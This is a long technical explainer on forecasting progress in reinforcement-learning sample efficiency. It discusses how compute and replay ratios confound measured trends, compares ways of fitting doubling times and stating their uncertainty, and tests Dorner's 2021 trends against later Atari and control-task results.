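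Continued growth in compute does not guarantee the published rate either. On the Gym curve, raising the replay ratio from 1 to 8 reduces the samples needed by a factor of 2.2. Raising it again from 8 to 64 would reduce them by a factor of only 1.4, even if the formula still held at that ratio.

The best number of updates per sample, or replay ratio, also depends on how hard samples are to collect. Rybkin and colleagues looked for the ratio that minimises the total of compute and samples, counting each Gym sample as 5 billion arithmetic operations to reflect the time it takes. The best ratio fell by a factor of about 3.4 for every tenfold increase in this total. Researchers who aim for higher scores in a simulator may therefore choose fewer updates per sample. A higher ratio would be better on a robot, where samples are much harder to collect.

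### When the gain itself depends on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that, for language models, the gains from better algorithms often can't be separated from the gains from more compute. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with individual innovations removed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain.

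Much of the difference seems to come from innovations that help more at larger scales. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, to transformers, which process many pieces at once. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The combined gain from all the innovations was about 20-fold at a small budget of 10^16 operations and about 3,360-fold when extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute.

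The measured rate also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers with the same modern design, each trained with more compute than the last. Relative to an LSTM, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year, doubling every 17 months, even if nobody invents a better algorithm during those years. Relative to a standard transformer, their efficiency doesn't grow, because the modern design is always twice as efficient.

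Gundlach and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their study, and their numbers do not apply to it. They measured training compute, not samples. The largest network in their experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are long extrapolations. They also acknowledge that better hyperparameters for LSTMs could narrow the gap.

In reinforcement learning, too, the gain from a better algorithm can depend on how much compute is used. Resets help most at high replay ratios, so they would appear much less valuable in a study at a ratio of 1 than in one at 128, where SAC fails without them. BBF's advantage over SR-SPR similarly grows with the width of the network. But across replay ratios, BBF's interquartile mean stayed about 45 percentage points above SR-SPR's, so a forecaster has to check each case.

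### Whether compute explains Dorner's trend

Dorner observed that growth in compute did not seem to explain most of the progress he measured. For Atari, the algorithms' settings support this observation. DQN and Rainbow have the same replay ratio, and both have three-layer image networks. At the same replay ratio, an algorithm that uses fewer samples makes proportionally fewer updates.

Individual updates did come to require more compute. For instance, Rainbow adds adjustable noise to its last layers to encourage exploration, and Schwarzer and colleagues found that this feature makes each pass through BBF's network take 2.5 times as much compute. Even if Rainbow's updates took 2.5 times as much compute as DQN's, total compute would still have fallen about fourfold in three years, because at a doubling time of 11 months the samples needed fall almost tenfold over that period.

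The case is weaker for continuous control, where Dorner credited learned simulations with an important part of the progress. His data also end before researchers began using resets to reach high replay ratios. BBF matches DQN with 500 times fewer samples but only about 16 times fewer updates, and each update trains a much larger network, so BBF may not use less total compute than DQN. Anyone who extends Dorner's trend with results from 2022 onwards should therefore check compute again.

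### Measuring both rates

A forecaster can separate the two sources of progress as follows:

1. Record the replay ratio, network size, batch size and GPU-hours next to each sample count, along with any simulated or planning steps. If a paper doesn't report compute, the formula above gives a rough figure for value-based agents, but it leaves out planning.
2. Rerun the main algorithms at several replay ratios, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Adjust the batch size and learning rate each time, since settings tuned for one ratio do worse at others. Note the samples and compute each run takes to reach the score threshold.
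3. Choose at least two compute budgets, one typical of the early papers and one typical of the recent ones. For each algorithm, find the fewest samples with which it reaches the threshold within each budget.
4. Fit one rate to the published records and another to the results at each budget. If they differ, report them all and state the budgets.
5. Use the published rate only for a future in which compute per run keeps growing as it did during the period measured. Use a matched rate if compute is expected to stay flat, and give the range between them if it is expected to grow more slowly.

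Step 2 takes a lot of compute, because the four ratios together require up to 15 times as many updates as a ratio of 1 alone. Even without these reruns, the compute figures from step 1 are useful. A new record that used no more compute than the previous one must come from a better algorithm or better settings. If it used more, the improvement in sample efficiency is an upper limit on the algorithm's contribution at the new budget, provided the old algorithm would also have improved with the extra compute.

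## Fitting a growth rate and stating its uncertainty

Once a forecaster has a date and a sample count for each algorithm that reaches the score threshold, the next step is to turn this list into a doubling time. The usual model is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log2(S) = a − t/D

Here S is the record sample count, t is the date in months, a is the height of the line at t = 0, and D is the doubling time. S halves every D months, which lowers log2(S) by 1, so the line falls by 1/D per month. If the record falls from 40 million samples to 10 million in 24 months, log2(S) falls by 2, or 1/12 per month, so D is 12 months.

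With more than two points, forecasters normally use least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. On a logarithmic scale, a reading that is 20% too high moves a point by the same distance whether the true count is a million or a hundred million. But a record stays flat for months and then drops, rather than falling along a line, so the fitted slope depends on how the forecaster treats the flat stretches.

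### Three ways to fit the same record

Suppose twelve papers on one task appear three months apart. The algorithm in the first needs 40 million samples, the one in the fifth needs 20 million, and the one in the ninth needs 10 million. The others do not improve on the record. Dorner describes three ways to fit such a series, which give different answers even in this tidy example.

| Fit | What the line has to match | Doubling time in the example |
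|---|---|---|
| All publications | The record on the date of each paper (12 points) | 13.4 months |
| Jumps only | The record on the dates when it changed (3 points) | 12.0 months |
| Continuous, ending with the last paper | The record at every moment for 33 months | 12.8 months |
| Continuous, ending nine months later | The record at every moment for 42 months | 15.6 months |

The jumps-only fit ignores the time since the last improvement. The all-publications fit accounts for stagnation, but only when somebody publishes, so its slope depends on the dates of papers that didn't improve the record. The continuous fit avoids this by treating the record as a step function of time. However, the forecaster has to choose an end date, and a weak early result strongly affects the fit if it held the record for long.

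Dorner used the all-publications fit for his main results because a single outlier affects it less than the jumps-only fit. The choice usually made little difference. One exception was a score of 2,000 on Humanoid, where the doubling time was 6.5 months with all publications, 4.2 with jumps only and 11.1 with the continuous fit. On the Control Suite, the continuous fit gave the shortest doubling times for most tasks because the earliest result there, from the D4PG algorithm, was weak.

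### One improvement at C51's score

The fits disagree most on Atari when the threshold is the median score of C51. At DQN's score, they roughly agree.

| Fit | C51's score: doubling time | C51's score: reduction in samples over five years | DQN's score: doubling time | DQN's score: reduction in samples over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All publications | 17.8 months | 10-fold | 10.8 months | 47-fold |
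| Jumps only | 1.2 months | 10^15-fold | 8.2 months | 160-fold |
| Continuous until November 2019 | 25.6 months | 5-fold | 10.4 months | 55-fold |
| Continuous until August 2020 | 42.6 months | 2.7-fold | 12.2 months | 30-fold |

A 10^15-fold reduction is absurd, since it would turn 200 million frames into a tiny fraction of one frame. The record at C51's score changed only once in three years, so the jumps-only fit has two points. A line through two points always fits them perfectly, so the forecaster can't tell from the fit that the slope is meaningless.

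One can work out roughly what happened. If the record drops once, by J doublings, a months into a period of T months, the continuous fit gives

D = T³ / (6 × J × a × (T − a))

A 4.5-fold drop (J = 2.17) about 2.6 months after C51's publication in July 2017 gives a jumps-only doubling time of 1.2 months. It also reproduces both continuous results to within half a month. (The caption of Dorner's table puts the first end date in 2018, but the calculation works only with the 2019 date in the table's heading.)

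Under this formula, the doubling time depends heavily on when the drop occurs. If the same drop had come halfway through the 28 months to November 2019, the continuous fit would have given 8.6 months instead of 25.6. If no further improvement follows, the doubling time grows roughly with the square of the period's length, so nine more months without a record raised it by two thirds.

Dorner suspects that a single noisy outlier may explain the poor fit at C51's score, because a reading that is too low can hold the record for years. At DQN's score, the series starts in 2015 and the record changed more regularly, so no single drop determines the slope. Nine months are also a smaller part of this series, which spans almost five years. Even so, the four results for DQN's score imply reductions ranging from 30-fold to 160-fold over five years.

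### How records turn noise into progress

The record is the lowest of many readings, so random error has probably made it too low. Suppose ten algorithms have the same true sample efficiency, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4. The first reading is right on average, but the lowest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations too low, which makes the best algorithm look 0.77 doublings better than it is. If the ten readings are published over two years, the record improves by an average of 0.77 doublings even though the algorithms are equally good. A forecaster who compares the first record with the last would find a doubling time of about 31 months.

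| Equally good algorithms published so far | How much too good the record looks, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 doublings |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.25 |

False progress is fastest at the start, when each new paper has a good chance of setting a record by luck, so it distorts trends most on young benchmarks such as the Control Suite in Dorner's study. The effect is proportional to the reading error. An error of a full doubling would make the ten algorithms seem to improve by 1.54 doublings in two years, a doubling time of 16 months.

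When algorithms do improve, the bias adds to the true trend. Suppose sample efficiency truly doubles every 12 months, so the number of samples needed halves twice in two years. With the same ten papers and an error of half a doubling, luck adds between 0 and 0.77 doublings on average, so the apparent doubling time is between 8.7 and 12 months. The bias is usually smaller than the maximum because an early algorithm needs more luck to compete with a later, better one.

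*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a similar problem. METR measures the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half of the time. The task lengths are noisy, since about 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of the true value. The tasks that look longest are therefore probably shorter than they seem, which inflates the time horizons of the best systems.

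Luck probably did not produce most of the progress in Dorner's data, though the evidence for this is weak. The number of published results on control tasks rose in 2019, which made lucky records more likely, but he saw no matching acceleration in the trend. The best protection against this bias is to measure each record-holder again with new runs, because the new sample count was not selected for being low. A forecaster can also avoid the bias by fitting all the sample counts instead of only the records. However, that trend doesn't measure progress in the best sample efficiency, since many of the results come from work that did not aim to save samples.

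### Why the usual regression error is too small

For the twelve papers in the example above, the all-publications fit gives a doubling time of 13.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.8 to 17.7 months. The calculation assumes twelve independent measurements, but there are only three, each repeated four times, because the record stays the same until someone beats it.

Suppose each of the three readings has an independent error of half a doubling. In this example, the slope depends only on the difference between the first and last records, and the errors in those two records alone give a 95% range of 8 to 44 months. The software's interval is far too narrow. More papers that fail to improve the record would make it narrower still, without adding any information about the three sample counts.

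Dorner reports the results of all three fits but no confidence intervals. This is better than reporting the software's interval, but readers have to guess how much the reading errors affect the results.

### Carrying the reading error through the fit

A more realistic range starts from the uncertainty of each sample count, which a forecaster can estimate from the number of runs and the fluctuations of the curve. A simulation then carries it through the fit:

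1. For each algorithm, draw a sample count at random from its range.
2. Work out the record again. Different algorithms may now hold it.
3. Fit the line and note the slope.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and report the middle 90% of the slopes.

The simulation should repeat every choice that depends on the data. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement in experimental research, fits two lines to one of its measures, with a break where the trend changes. It chooses the break date again in each of 1,000 simulated datasets, so the uncertainty in the doubling time includes the uncertainty about that date.

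This procedure widens the range but does not remove the best-of-many bias. If anything, it increases the bias, because the simulated readings contain the original errors as well as new ones. The SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate") method is meant to correct for this bias. The analyst adds increasing amounts of artificial noise, measures how the result changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. METR created 200 noisier datasets for each noise level and concluded that the correction could reduce the time horizons of the best systems by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

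The ten equally good algorithms show why the correction is so uncertain. Doubling the variance of the noise raises their false progress from 0.77 to 1.09 doublings. METR assumed that results change exponentially with added variance. Extrapolating exponentially from these two values to zero noise leaves 0.54 doublings of false progress, although the right answer is zero. A square-root curve would give zero, but a forecaster who did not know the answer would have little reason to choose it.

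### Resampling whole papers

Sample counts from the same paper reflect the same code base, evaluation protocol and team habits, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. The usual bootstrap draws individual results as if they were independent. A cluster bootstrap draws whole papers instead, which keeps each paper's results together.

The 231 language models studied by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) were not all independent, because some papers contributed many models. One contributed 14. In their main analysis, they kept at most three models per paper and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They then estimated the correlation between models from the same paper, which was about 0.45, and resampled by cluster. This gave a halving time of 8.1 months,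 with an interval of 2.9 to 13.8 months.

A correlation of 0.45 greatly reduces the information in the largest groups. For estimating an average, n results with correlation ρ contain about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results, so the 14 models from a single paper count as about two.

Resampling papers would work poorly on Dorner's Atari data, because seven of the thirteen curves come from the Rainbow paper. With six or seven source papers in total, about a third of random draws would leave that paper out, and with it DQN and most of the other early algorithms. The bootstrap is also unreliable for records in general, because a draw often misses the paper that holds the record but can never include a better result than those already published. With so few papers, leaving them out one at a time is more informative.

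### Leaving out one record at a time

To test how much the growth rate depends on any single paper, the forecaster removes one paper, recalculates the record from the rest, and refits the line. In the twelve-paper example, removing the paper that lowered the record to 20 million samples only changes the doubling time from 13.4 to 13.6 months. Removing the paper that lowered it to 10 million raises the doubling time to 27 months, assuming that no other paper got below 20 million. About half of the measured rate therefore depends on that one result, so its training curve is the first one to check.

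*Think Fast* (2026) applies this test to the time horizons of language models that answer without writing out their reasoning. The estimated doubling time was robust to leaving out any single model or benchmark. Adding longer, multi-step tasks shortened the estimate by about 50 days, to 319 days, with an interval of 155 to 612 days. An estimate can pass every leave-one-out check and still be uncertain by a factor of four, because these checks detect dependence on single items, not a general shortage of data.

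### Pooling tasks

A forecaster with several tasks can fit each one separately, which gives noisy estimates, or fit a single rate to all of them, which hides real differences. A hierarchical model is a compromise that assumes each task has its own rate but that the rates cluster around a common average. It moves each estimate towards that average, moving the noisiest furthest.

For example, Dorner's doubling time of 24 months for 1,000 points on Hopper is a rate of 0.5 doublings a year, while the average rate over his ten Gym results is 1.3. If the Hopper estimate has a standard error of 0.5, and true rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5, the two rates get equal weight. The pooled estimate is then 0.9 doublings a year, or a doubling time of about 13 months. If the standard error were 0.25 instead, the pooled doubling time would be about 18 months.

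The model should average rates, not doubling times. The ten Gym doubling times have a mean of 11.3 months, but their mean rate of 1.3 doublings a year corresponds to a doubling time of 9.2 months. Over five years, the first figure implies a 40-fold reduction in samples and the second a 90-fold reduction. Doubling times are also hard to interpret when there may have been no progress, because a slope of zero means an infinite doubling time. When Ho and colleagues restricted their data to older kinds of network, they estimated a doubling time of 8.8 months, with an interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. The negative end means that the data are compatible with algorithms getting worse, which an interval for the slope would show more clearly.

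Held-out data can help decide how much to pool. Ho and colleagues found that giving each of their three benchmarks its own rate predicted held-out data no better than one shared rate. When METR fitted curves relating each system's success to task length, giving all systems the same steepness predicted held-out tasks better than estimating it separately for each system. A single shared rate would be harder to defend for tasks as different as Hopper and Humanoid. A hierarchical model for them should also include a term for each paper, because the same algorithms appear on several tasks and the errors are not independent.

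### Reporting the spread across methods

None of these methods covers every source of uncertainty, so the forecaster should report several of them side by side. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon and found that it doubled about every seven months, is a good example. It estimates when systems will manage tasks that take a person a month, and charts how much each source of error changes the estimate. Separate rows show the effects of resampling the tasks, the runs and the models, varying the fitting choices, and adding noise to the human timings, with 10,000 simulated datasets per row. Readers can see which of these matters most. According to the caption, the chart excludes future changes in the trend and differences between the tests and real work, which account for most of the uncertainty.

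An estimate can be imprecise even when different analyses give similar results. In *TasteVal*, one measure has a median doubling time of 13.5 months, and changing the analysis moves that median only between 11.9 and 14.7 months. But the middle 80% of the simulated values runs from 9.5 to 22.3 months. At C51's score, by contrast, the choice of fit mattered more than anything else. A forecaster needs to report both the spread between analyses and the spread of the simulated values.

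A useful summary of a record of samples needed would give the doubling time from all three of Dorner's fits, with at least two end dates for the continuous fit. It would also give the range of doubling times from the simulated reading errors, and the highest and lowest values from leaving out papers one at a time. It should state how often the record changed, because a doubling time based on only one or two changes isn't worth extrapolating.

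### Estimates for language models

Researchers have far more data on language models than Dorner had on Atari, yet their estimates are no more certain. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed these estimates in a February 2026 newsletter essay. It concluded that the computation needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, but that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The essay's author co-wrote Ho and colleagues' study and criticises that study too.

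The essay also lists estimates from Scher (2025), a second study by Ho and others (2025), and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). The intervals differ in kind. Scher's is an 80% interval, while the ranges for the second study's main and direct approaches span estimates for different groups of models.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, interval from updated data | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | 7.6 months (2.0 to 20.5) |
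| Scher, overall judgement | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 2.8 months (1.6 to 12) |
| Second study by Ho and others, main approach | 6-fold (2 to 50) | 4.6 months (2.1 to 12) |
| The same study, least squares | 20-fold (7 to 40) | 2.8 months (2.3 to 4.3) |
| The same study, direct observation | 10-fold (2 to 400) | 3.6 months (1.4 to 12) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold (2 to 40) | 7.6 months (2.3 to 12) |

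The central estimate in the second study by Ho and others depends on the method, as it did in Dorner's three fits, and ranges from 6-fold to 20-fold a year. Some fits to a handful of points are as absurd as the jumps-only result for C51. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. A line fitted to those two points would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, per year.

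The order-of-magnitude problem comes from assuming that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption is false and can bias the estimated rate in either direction. Laboratories choose how much data and computation to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms use less data, the fit underestimates the value of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If they use more, the fit underestimates progress.

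Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true growth rate at 45% a year, a doubling time of about 18 months. With a correlation of −0.5 between algorithm quality and dataset size, the fitted rate was 93% a year, a doubling time of about 9 months. With a correlation of +0.5, it was 16.5% a year, a doubling time of about 50 months. The exact values depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

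Whitfill also found a hint that Ho and colleagues' estimated rate of progress is too high. The exponent that describes how quickly a model's error falls with more data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but about 0.04 in their fit. The estimated rate is inversely proportional to this exponent, so it could be too high by a factor of nine, and the halving time would then be more than six years instead of 8.4 months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the experiments and the historical data differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data.

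The same bias can affect estimates of sample efficiency if a forecaster adds compute to the log-linear model as a second variable. Researchers choose the replay ratio to suit their algorithm, so the forecaster may attribute gains from the algorithm to the extra updates, or the reverse. Whitfill prefers an experiment that assigns compute independently of the algorithm, for example by running every algorithm at the same set of replay ratios.

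Epoch AI still considers rapid progress likely, partly because different approaches all suggest it. The author's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) is more sceptical about such agreement, because the three published halving times it compares (8, 6 and 7½ months) measure different things. The 8-month figure is Ho and colleagues' estimate for training, and the essay attributes most of that progress to two changes whose benefits grew as models became larger. The 6-month figure comes from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and may include work that only keeps new hardware running efficiently. The 7½-month figure is for the cost of using a finished model rather than training one.

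The essay also gives an example of a single figure that combines several kinds of progress. Training a model to the level of GPT-2 became about 600 times cheaper in seven years, so the cost halved every 9 months. As a rough guess, the essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 2.5 to technical optimisation and 5 to better learning algorithms. If those factors are right, the efficiency of the learning algorithms alone doubled about every three years.

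## Testing the 2021 trends against later results

Dorner's data end in August 2020, so later results could not have influenced his fits and can be used to test them. His shortest doubling times, for pixel-based control, did not hold at all. The 11-month doubling time for Atari held up better. It matches the average rate from 2015 to 2023, but progress was faster than average before Rainbow and slower afterwards. The best scores on Atari 100k seem to have risen little since 2021.

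### Learning to walk from two samples

Dorner used the Walker Walk task to warn against extrapolation. The number of samples needed to score 400 on it had halved every 4.5 months, and at that rate a single sample would be enough within six and a half years.

His trend line falls to one sample after six and a half years. That is 78 months, or 17.3 halvings, so the line must have started at about 165,000 samples (2^17.3). If it starts in August 2020, it reaches one sample in February 2027 and is at about two in October 2026.

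After two samples, an agent has tried two actions and received two rewards. That is too little for it to learn to keep the figure upright for a 1,000-step episode, so the extrapolation has failed regardless of the current record.

The size of the failure depends on the current record, because each possible record implies a different doubling time when measured from 165,000 samples in August 2020.

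| Samples needed in October 2026 | Reduction since August 2020 | Doubling time over the period |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7-fold | 102 months |
| 50,000 | 3.3-fold | 43 months |
| 20,000 | 8-fold | 24 months |
| 10,000 | 17-fold | 18 months |
| 1,000 (one episode) | 165-fold | 10 months |
| 2 (the extrapolated trend) | About 80,000-fold | 4.5 months |

Even if an agent could learn to walk from one episode, the doubling time would be 10 months, more than twice the original estimate. Agents may also use samples before they start to learn. Dreamer, one of the algorithms in Dorner's comparison, took 5,000 random steps before it began training its policy (its rule for choosing actions). If an agent did the same and then learned instantly, the doubling time would be about 15 months.

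The trend for 400 points on Cheetah Run was steeper still, with a doubling time of 3.7 months. That implies a million-fold reduction in the samples needed between August 2020 and October 2026. DrQ already scored 344 on this task after 100,000 steps in 2020, so the record for reaching 400 points was probably far below a million steps. If the trend had continued, reaching 400 points would now take less than one sample.

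Researchers have since turned to harder control tasks. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five agents on ten tasks, including Cheetah Run but not Walker Walk. Their own agent, EADream, learns to predict which parts of the image are about to change. After a million simulator steps, it scored 874 on Cheetah Run. DreamerV3, the agent it builds on, scored 729, and the other three scored between 474 and 691.

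These scores also cast doubt on the slower trend for 800 points, where Dorner's doubling time of 9.2 months implies a 134-fold reduction in the number of steps needed by January 2026. Even if the record in 2020 was as high as 5 million steps, the length of training in the Dreamer paper, it should have fallen to about 37,000. To match that, EADream would have had to reach 800 points in the first 4% of its training and gain only 74 more in the rest. That is unlikely, though a different agent may hold the record at this threshold.

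The weak D4PG baseline and the short period probably made the control trends too steep. Several teams had just started working on sample efficiency then, so the easiest improvements came close together.

### From 200 million frames to 400,000

On Atari, the threshold with the longest history is DQN's own score, which DQN reached in February 2015 after 200 million frames. The Rainbow paper reported in October 2017 that Rainbow matched it after about 7 million. If sample efficiency doubles every 11 months, the number of frames needed should have fallen to about 100,000 by May 2023 and should be about 8,000, or just over two minutes of play, by October 2026.

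BBF provides the best check because Schwarzer and colleagues tested it on 55 games rather than only the 26 in Atari 100k. In May 2023, BBF trained on 400,000 frames roughly matched DQN.

| Starting point | Frames needed at the start | Frames expected by May 2023 with an 11-month doubling time | Actual doubling time up to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, February 2015 | 200 million | 390,000 | 11.0 months |
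| Rainbow, October 2017 | 7 million | 100,000 | 16.2 months |

The forecast almost exactly matches the average rate of progress since DQN, but Dorner fitted his trend to results from 2015 to 2020, so agreement over those years does not test it. The number of frames needed halved every 6.6 months between DQN and Rainbow and every 16.2 months between Rainbow and BBF, so the 11-month average describes neither period well. The later rate may be even slower, because the best result in Dorner's data dates from 2018 and probably needed somewhat fewer frames than Rainbow's 7 million.

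The result also depends on when the improvement happened. EfficientZero scored about as well as BBF on the 26 games in November 2021. If it could also have matched DQN on the larger set, the doubling time from Rainbow would be 12 months, close to the forecast. But if nobody has improved on BBF's 400,000 frames by October 2026, the doubling time from Rainbow to that date is 26 months.

Results for the 26 games alone cannot extend this series, because leaving out hard games raises the median. The two games missing from BBF's 55 matter much less. Dorner kept another 55-game result in his score data because the missing games hardly affected the median. However, his threshold is a median, while Schwarzer and colleagues mainly use the interquartile mean.

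BBF needed at least 16 times fewer samples than DQN, Rainbow and IQN to reach human level on the 26 games. IQN is the most recent of those three, from June 2018, and an 11-month doubling time implies a 41-fold reduction between then and May 2023. The comparison doesn't rule out a reduction that large, because 16-fold is only a lower limit.

BBF needed a fifth as many samples as SR-SPR, the agent it builds on, and came out less than a year later. At Dorner's rate, a fivefold gain would take more than two years. But EfficientZero had already reached human level with 100,000 steps in 2021, so BBF barely improved on the record.

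### Atari 100k since 2019

Atari 100k has kept the same games and sample budget since 2019, which makes progress easier to follow. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven earlier agents with a new one. The new agent averages the estimates of several networks. It also limits a feedback loop in DQN-type agents. In this loop, a reward for one action also raises the estimated value of repeating that action on the next screen, because the two screens look similar. That higher estimate then raises the estimated value of the first action again.

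The table below combines their figures with those of Schwarzer and colleagues, Peng and colleagues and the older comparisons. All scores are percentages of human level.

| Agent | Year | Interquartile mean | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | Not available | 10 to 14 | 37 |
| DER | 2019 | 18 | 19 | 35 |
| SPR | 2020 | 34 | 42 | 65 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 102 | 109 to 116 | 190 to 194 |
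| IRIS | 2022 | 50 | 29 | 105 |
| BBF | 2023 | 105 | 92 | 225 |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 64 | 37 | 146 |
| Simulus | 2025 | 91 | 74 | 161 |
| EASimulus | January 2026 | 100 | 77 | 182 |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | August 2026 | 107 | 105 | 180 |

The best interquartile mean in the table rose from 18% in 2019 to 34% in 2020. Most of the progress came in November 2021, when EfficientZero tripled that score, which has gained only five points since. EfficientZero still has a higher median than the newest agent, but BBF has the highest mean.

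Some later agents were catching up with earlier ones instead of setting records. IRIS, DIAMOND, Simulus and EASimulus all practise inside a learned simulation of the game, and the best interquartile mean among them doubled between 2022 and 2026. Peng and colleagues describe EASimulus as the first agent with a learned model to exceed human level on this measure, but they exclude agents that search through possible moves before acting. EfficientZero, which uses both a learned model and such a search, exceeded human level in 2021. A forecaster who followed only agents without search would therefore date the milestone more than four years later.

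Under the rough relation used earlier, where doubling a score takes about four times as many samples, going from 102% to 107% is equivalent to needing about 10% fewer samples. An 11-month doubling time would have cut the samples needed 36-fold over the same 57 months, and an agent that had kept up with it would have an interquartile mean of about 570%. The relation comes from much larger sample budgets, but no plausible alternative relation would close a gap this large.

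Even the five-point gain is uncertain. EfficientZero's score comes from three runs per game, and Chen and colleagues' table gives no intervals. Scores for the same algorithm can also differ by more than five points between papers. DreamerV3's median is 47% in Chen and colleagues' table but 58% in Peng and colleagues' table, which uses a reimplementation. For DIAMOND, the two papers report identical means, medians and interquartile means, so they probably copied the same measurement.

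The true record may also be higher than any result in the table. Chen and colleagues left out EfficientZero and its successor, EfficientZero V2, which Feigenbaum and colleagues mention among recent methods with strong results. EfficientZero V2 would have to be several times better than every agent in the table to put Atari 100k back on the 11-month trend.

Adding compute has not restored the earlier pace either. Feigenbaum and colleagues' five-network version of BBF raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96%, but took about eight times the computation. By the same rough relation, that gain is worth about a quarter of the samples. Both agents used a replay ratio of 2 to save compute, and the improved score is still below BBF's 105% at a ratio of 8. Widening BBF's network to about as many parameters as the five networks combined took 14 times the computation and lowered the score to 72%.

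Part of the slowdown may be due to a change in researchers' goals. Once BBF had reached human level, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed new goals for sample-efficient learning on Atari. But an agent that reaches human level on average can still fall short of it in many games. Chen and colleagues' agent beats the human tester on 14 of the 26 games, compared with 12 for BBF. In Private Eye, EASimulus scores 100 points and the human tester scores 69,571.

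### Harder thresholds

Sample efficiency has improved much faster at a threshold that early agents could not reach. Agent57, published in March 2020, was the first agent to beat the human score on all 57 games. In 2022, Kapturowski and colleagues reported a 200-fold reduction in the samples needed to do this. Over about two and a half years, that is one doubling in sample efficiency every four months.

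The Gym tasks showed a similar pattern, with faster trends at higher thresholds. Agent57's developers aimed to beat humans on every game rather than to use few samples, so later researchers had a lot of room to improve sample efficiency. A rate based on two results is also very uncertain, as the jumps-only fit at C51's score showed.

In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) study ten games on which progress has been slow, including Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that tries single joystick movements at random may hardly ever find a reward in such games. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns skills that last several movements and can choose one as if it were a single action. It can find these skills before it has found any reward, by looking for features of the game that change slowly as it plays. A large change in these features often means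 that it has reached somewhere new.

Lintunen and Machado report the best results so far on these ten games among agents that learn from a single stream of play. A trend measured at DQN's median score would show almost none of this progress.

### What people forecast after EfficientZero

EfficientZero led several people to compare its result with earlier forecasts or to make new ones. It makes three main changes to an earlier agent, MuZero:

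- The network learns to predict its own internal description of the next screen. This gives it something to learn from even when rewards are rare.
- It predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the exact step at which each reward will arrive.
- When it learns from old experience, it relies on shorter sequences of past rewards, because its current policy would no longer choose the same actions.

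Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn. The median fell from 116% to 34% without the first, 55% without the second and 86% without the third.

Dorner's plot of score against samples included agents not designed for sample efficiency. When he posted a version of it in an online discussion of EfficientZero in 2021, a critic objected that the trend depended on the order in which researchers had pursued different goals. If they had published the data-efficient version of Rainbow before the original, the same two agents would have shown no progress in sample efficiency.

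The critic also thought the plot left out DrQ and SPR. The study's data included both, with SPR under an earlier name, but the plot showed only the best results for each year. The study's author agreed that changing goals made trends over time hard to interpret, and suggested analyzing Atari 100k separately. He had not attempted this in the original study because the benchmark was too new.

He judged that EfficientZero was not far off the trend, though somewhat better than he had expected for that year. Whether this is right depends on how steeply scores rise with samples. The interquartile mean score tripled in the 16 months between SPR and EfficientZero. If doubling a score takes four times the samples, this is equivalent to a tenfold reduction in samples, with sample efficiency doubling every 5 months. If scores instead rise in proportion to samples at such small budgets, the reduction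 is threefold and the doubling time is 10 months, close to his estimate. One participant in the discussion thought EfficientZero's training curve did look roughly straight.

Another commentator, who had written a detailed explanation of EfficientZero, expected rapid further progress. The commentator reasoned that since one paper had found three useful changes, none of them a large conceptual step, there were probably many more to find. The commentator predicted that sample efficiency would improve by at least 25% about 6 months after publication and by at least 100% about 24 months after.

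Just over a year later, the commentator conceded that the first part of the prediction had been wrong, because EfficientZero still held the record. The second part also failed on Atari 100k, at least among the agents in the table. By the rough relation between scores and samples, a 100% gain would have raised the interquartile mean to about 142%, but BBF, published 18 months after EfficientZero, reached 105%. The prediction also allowed for unpublished results, which nobody outside the laboratories can check.

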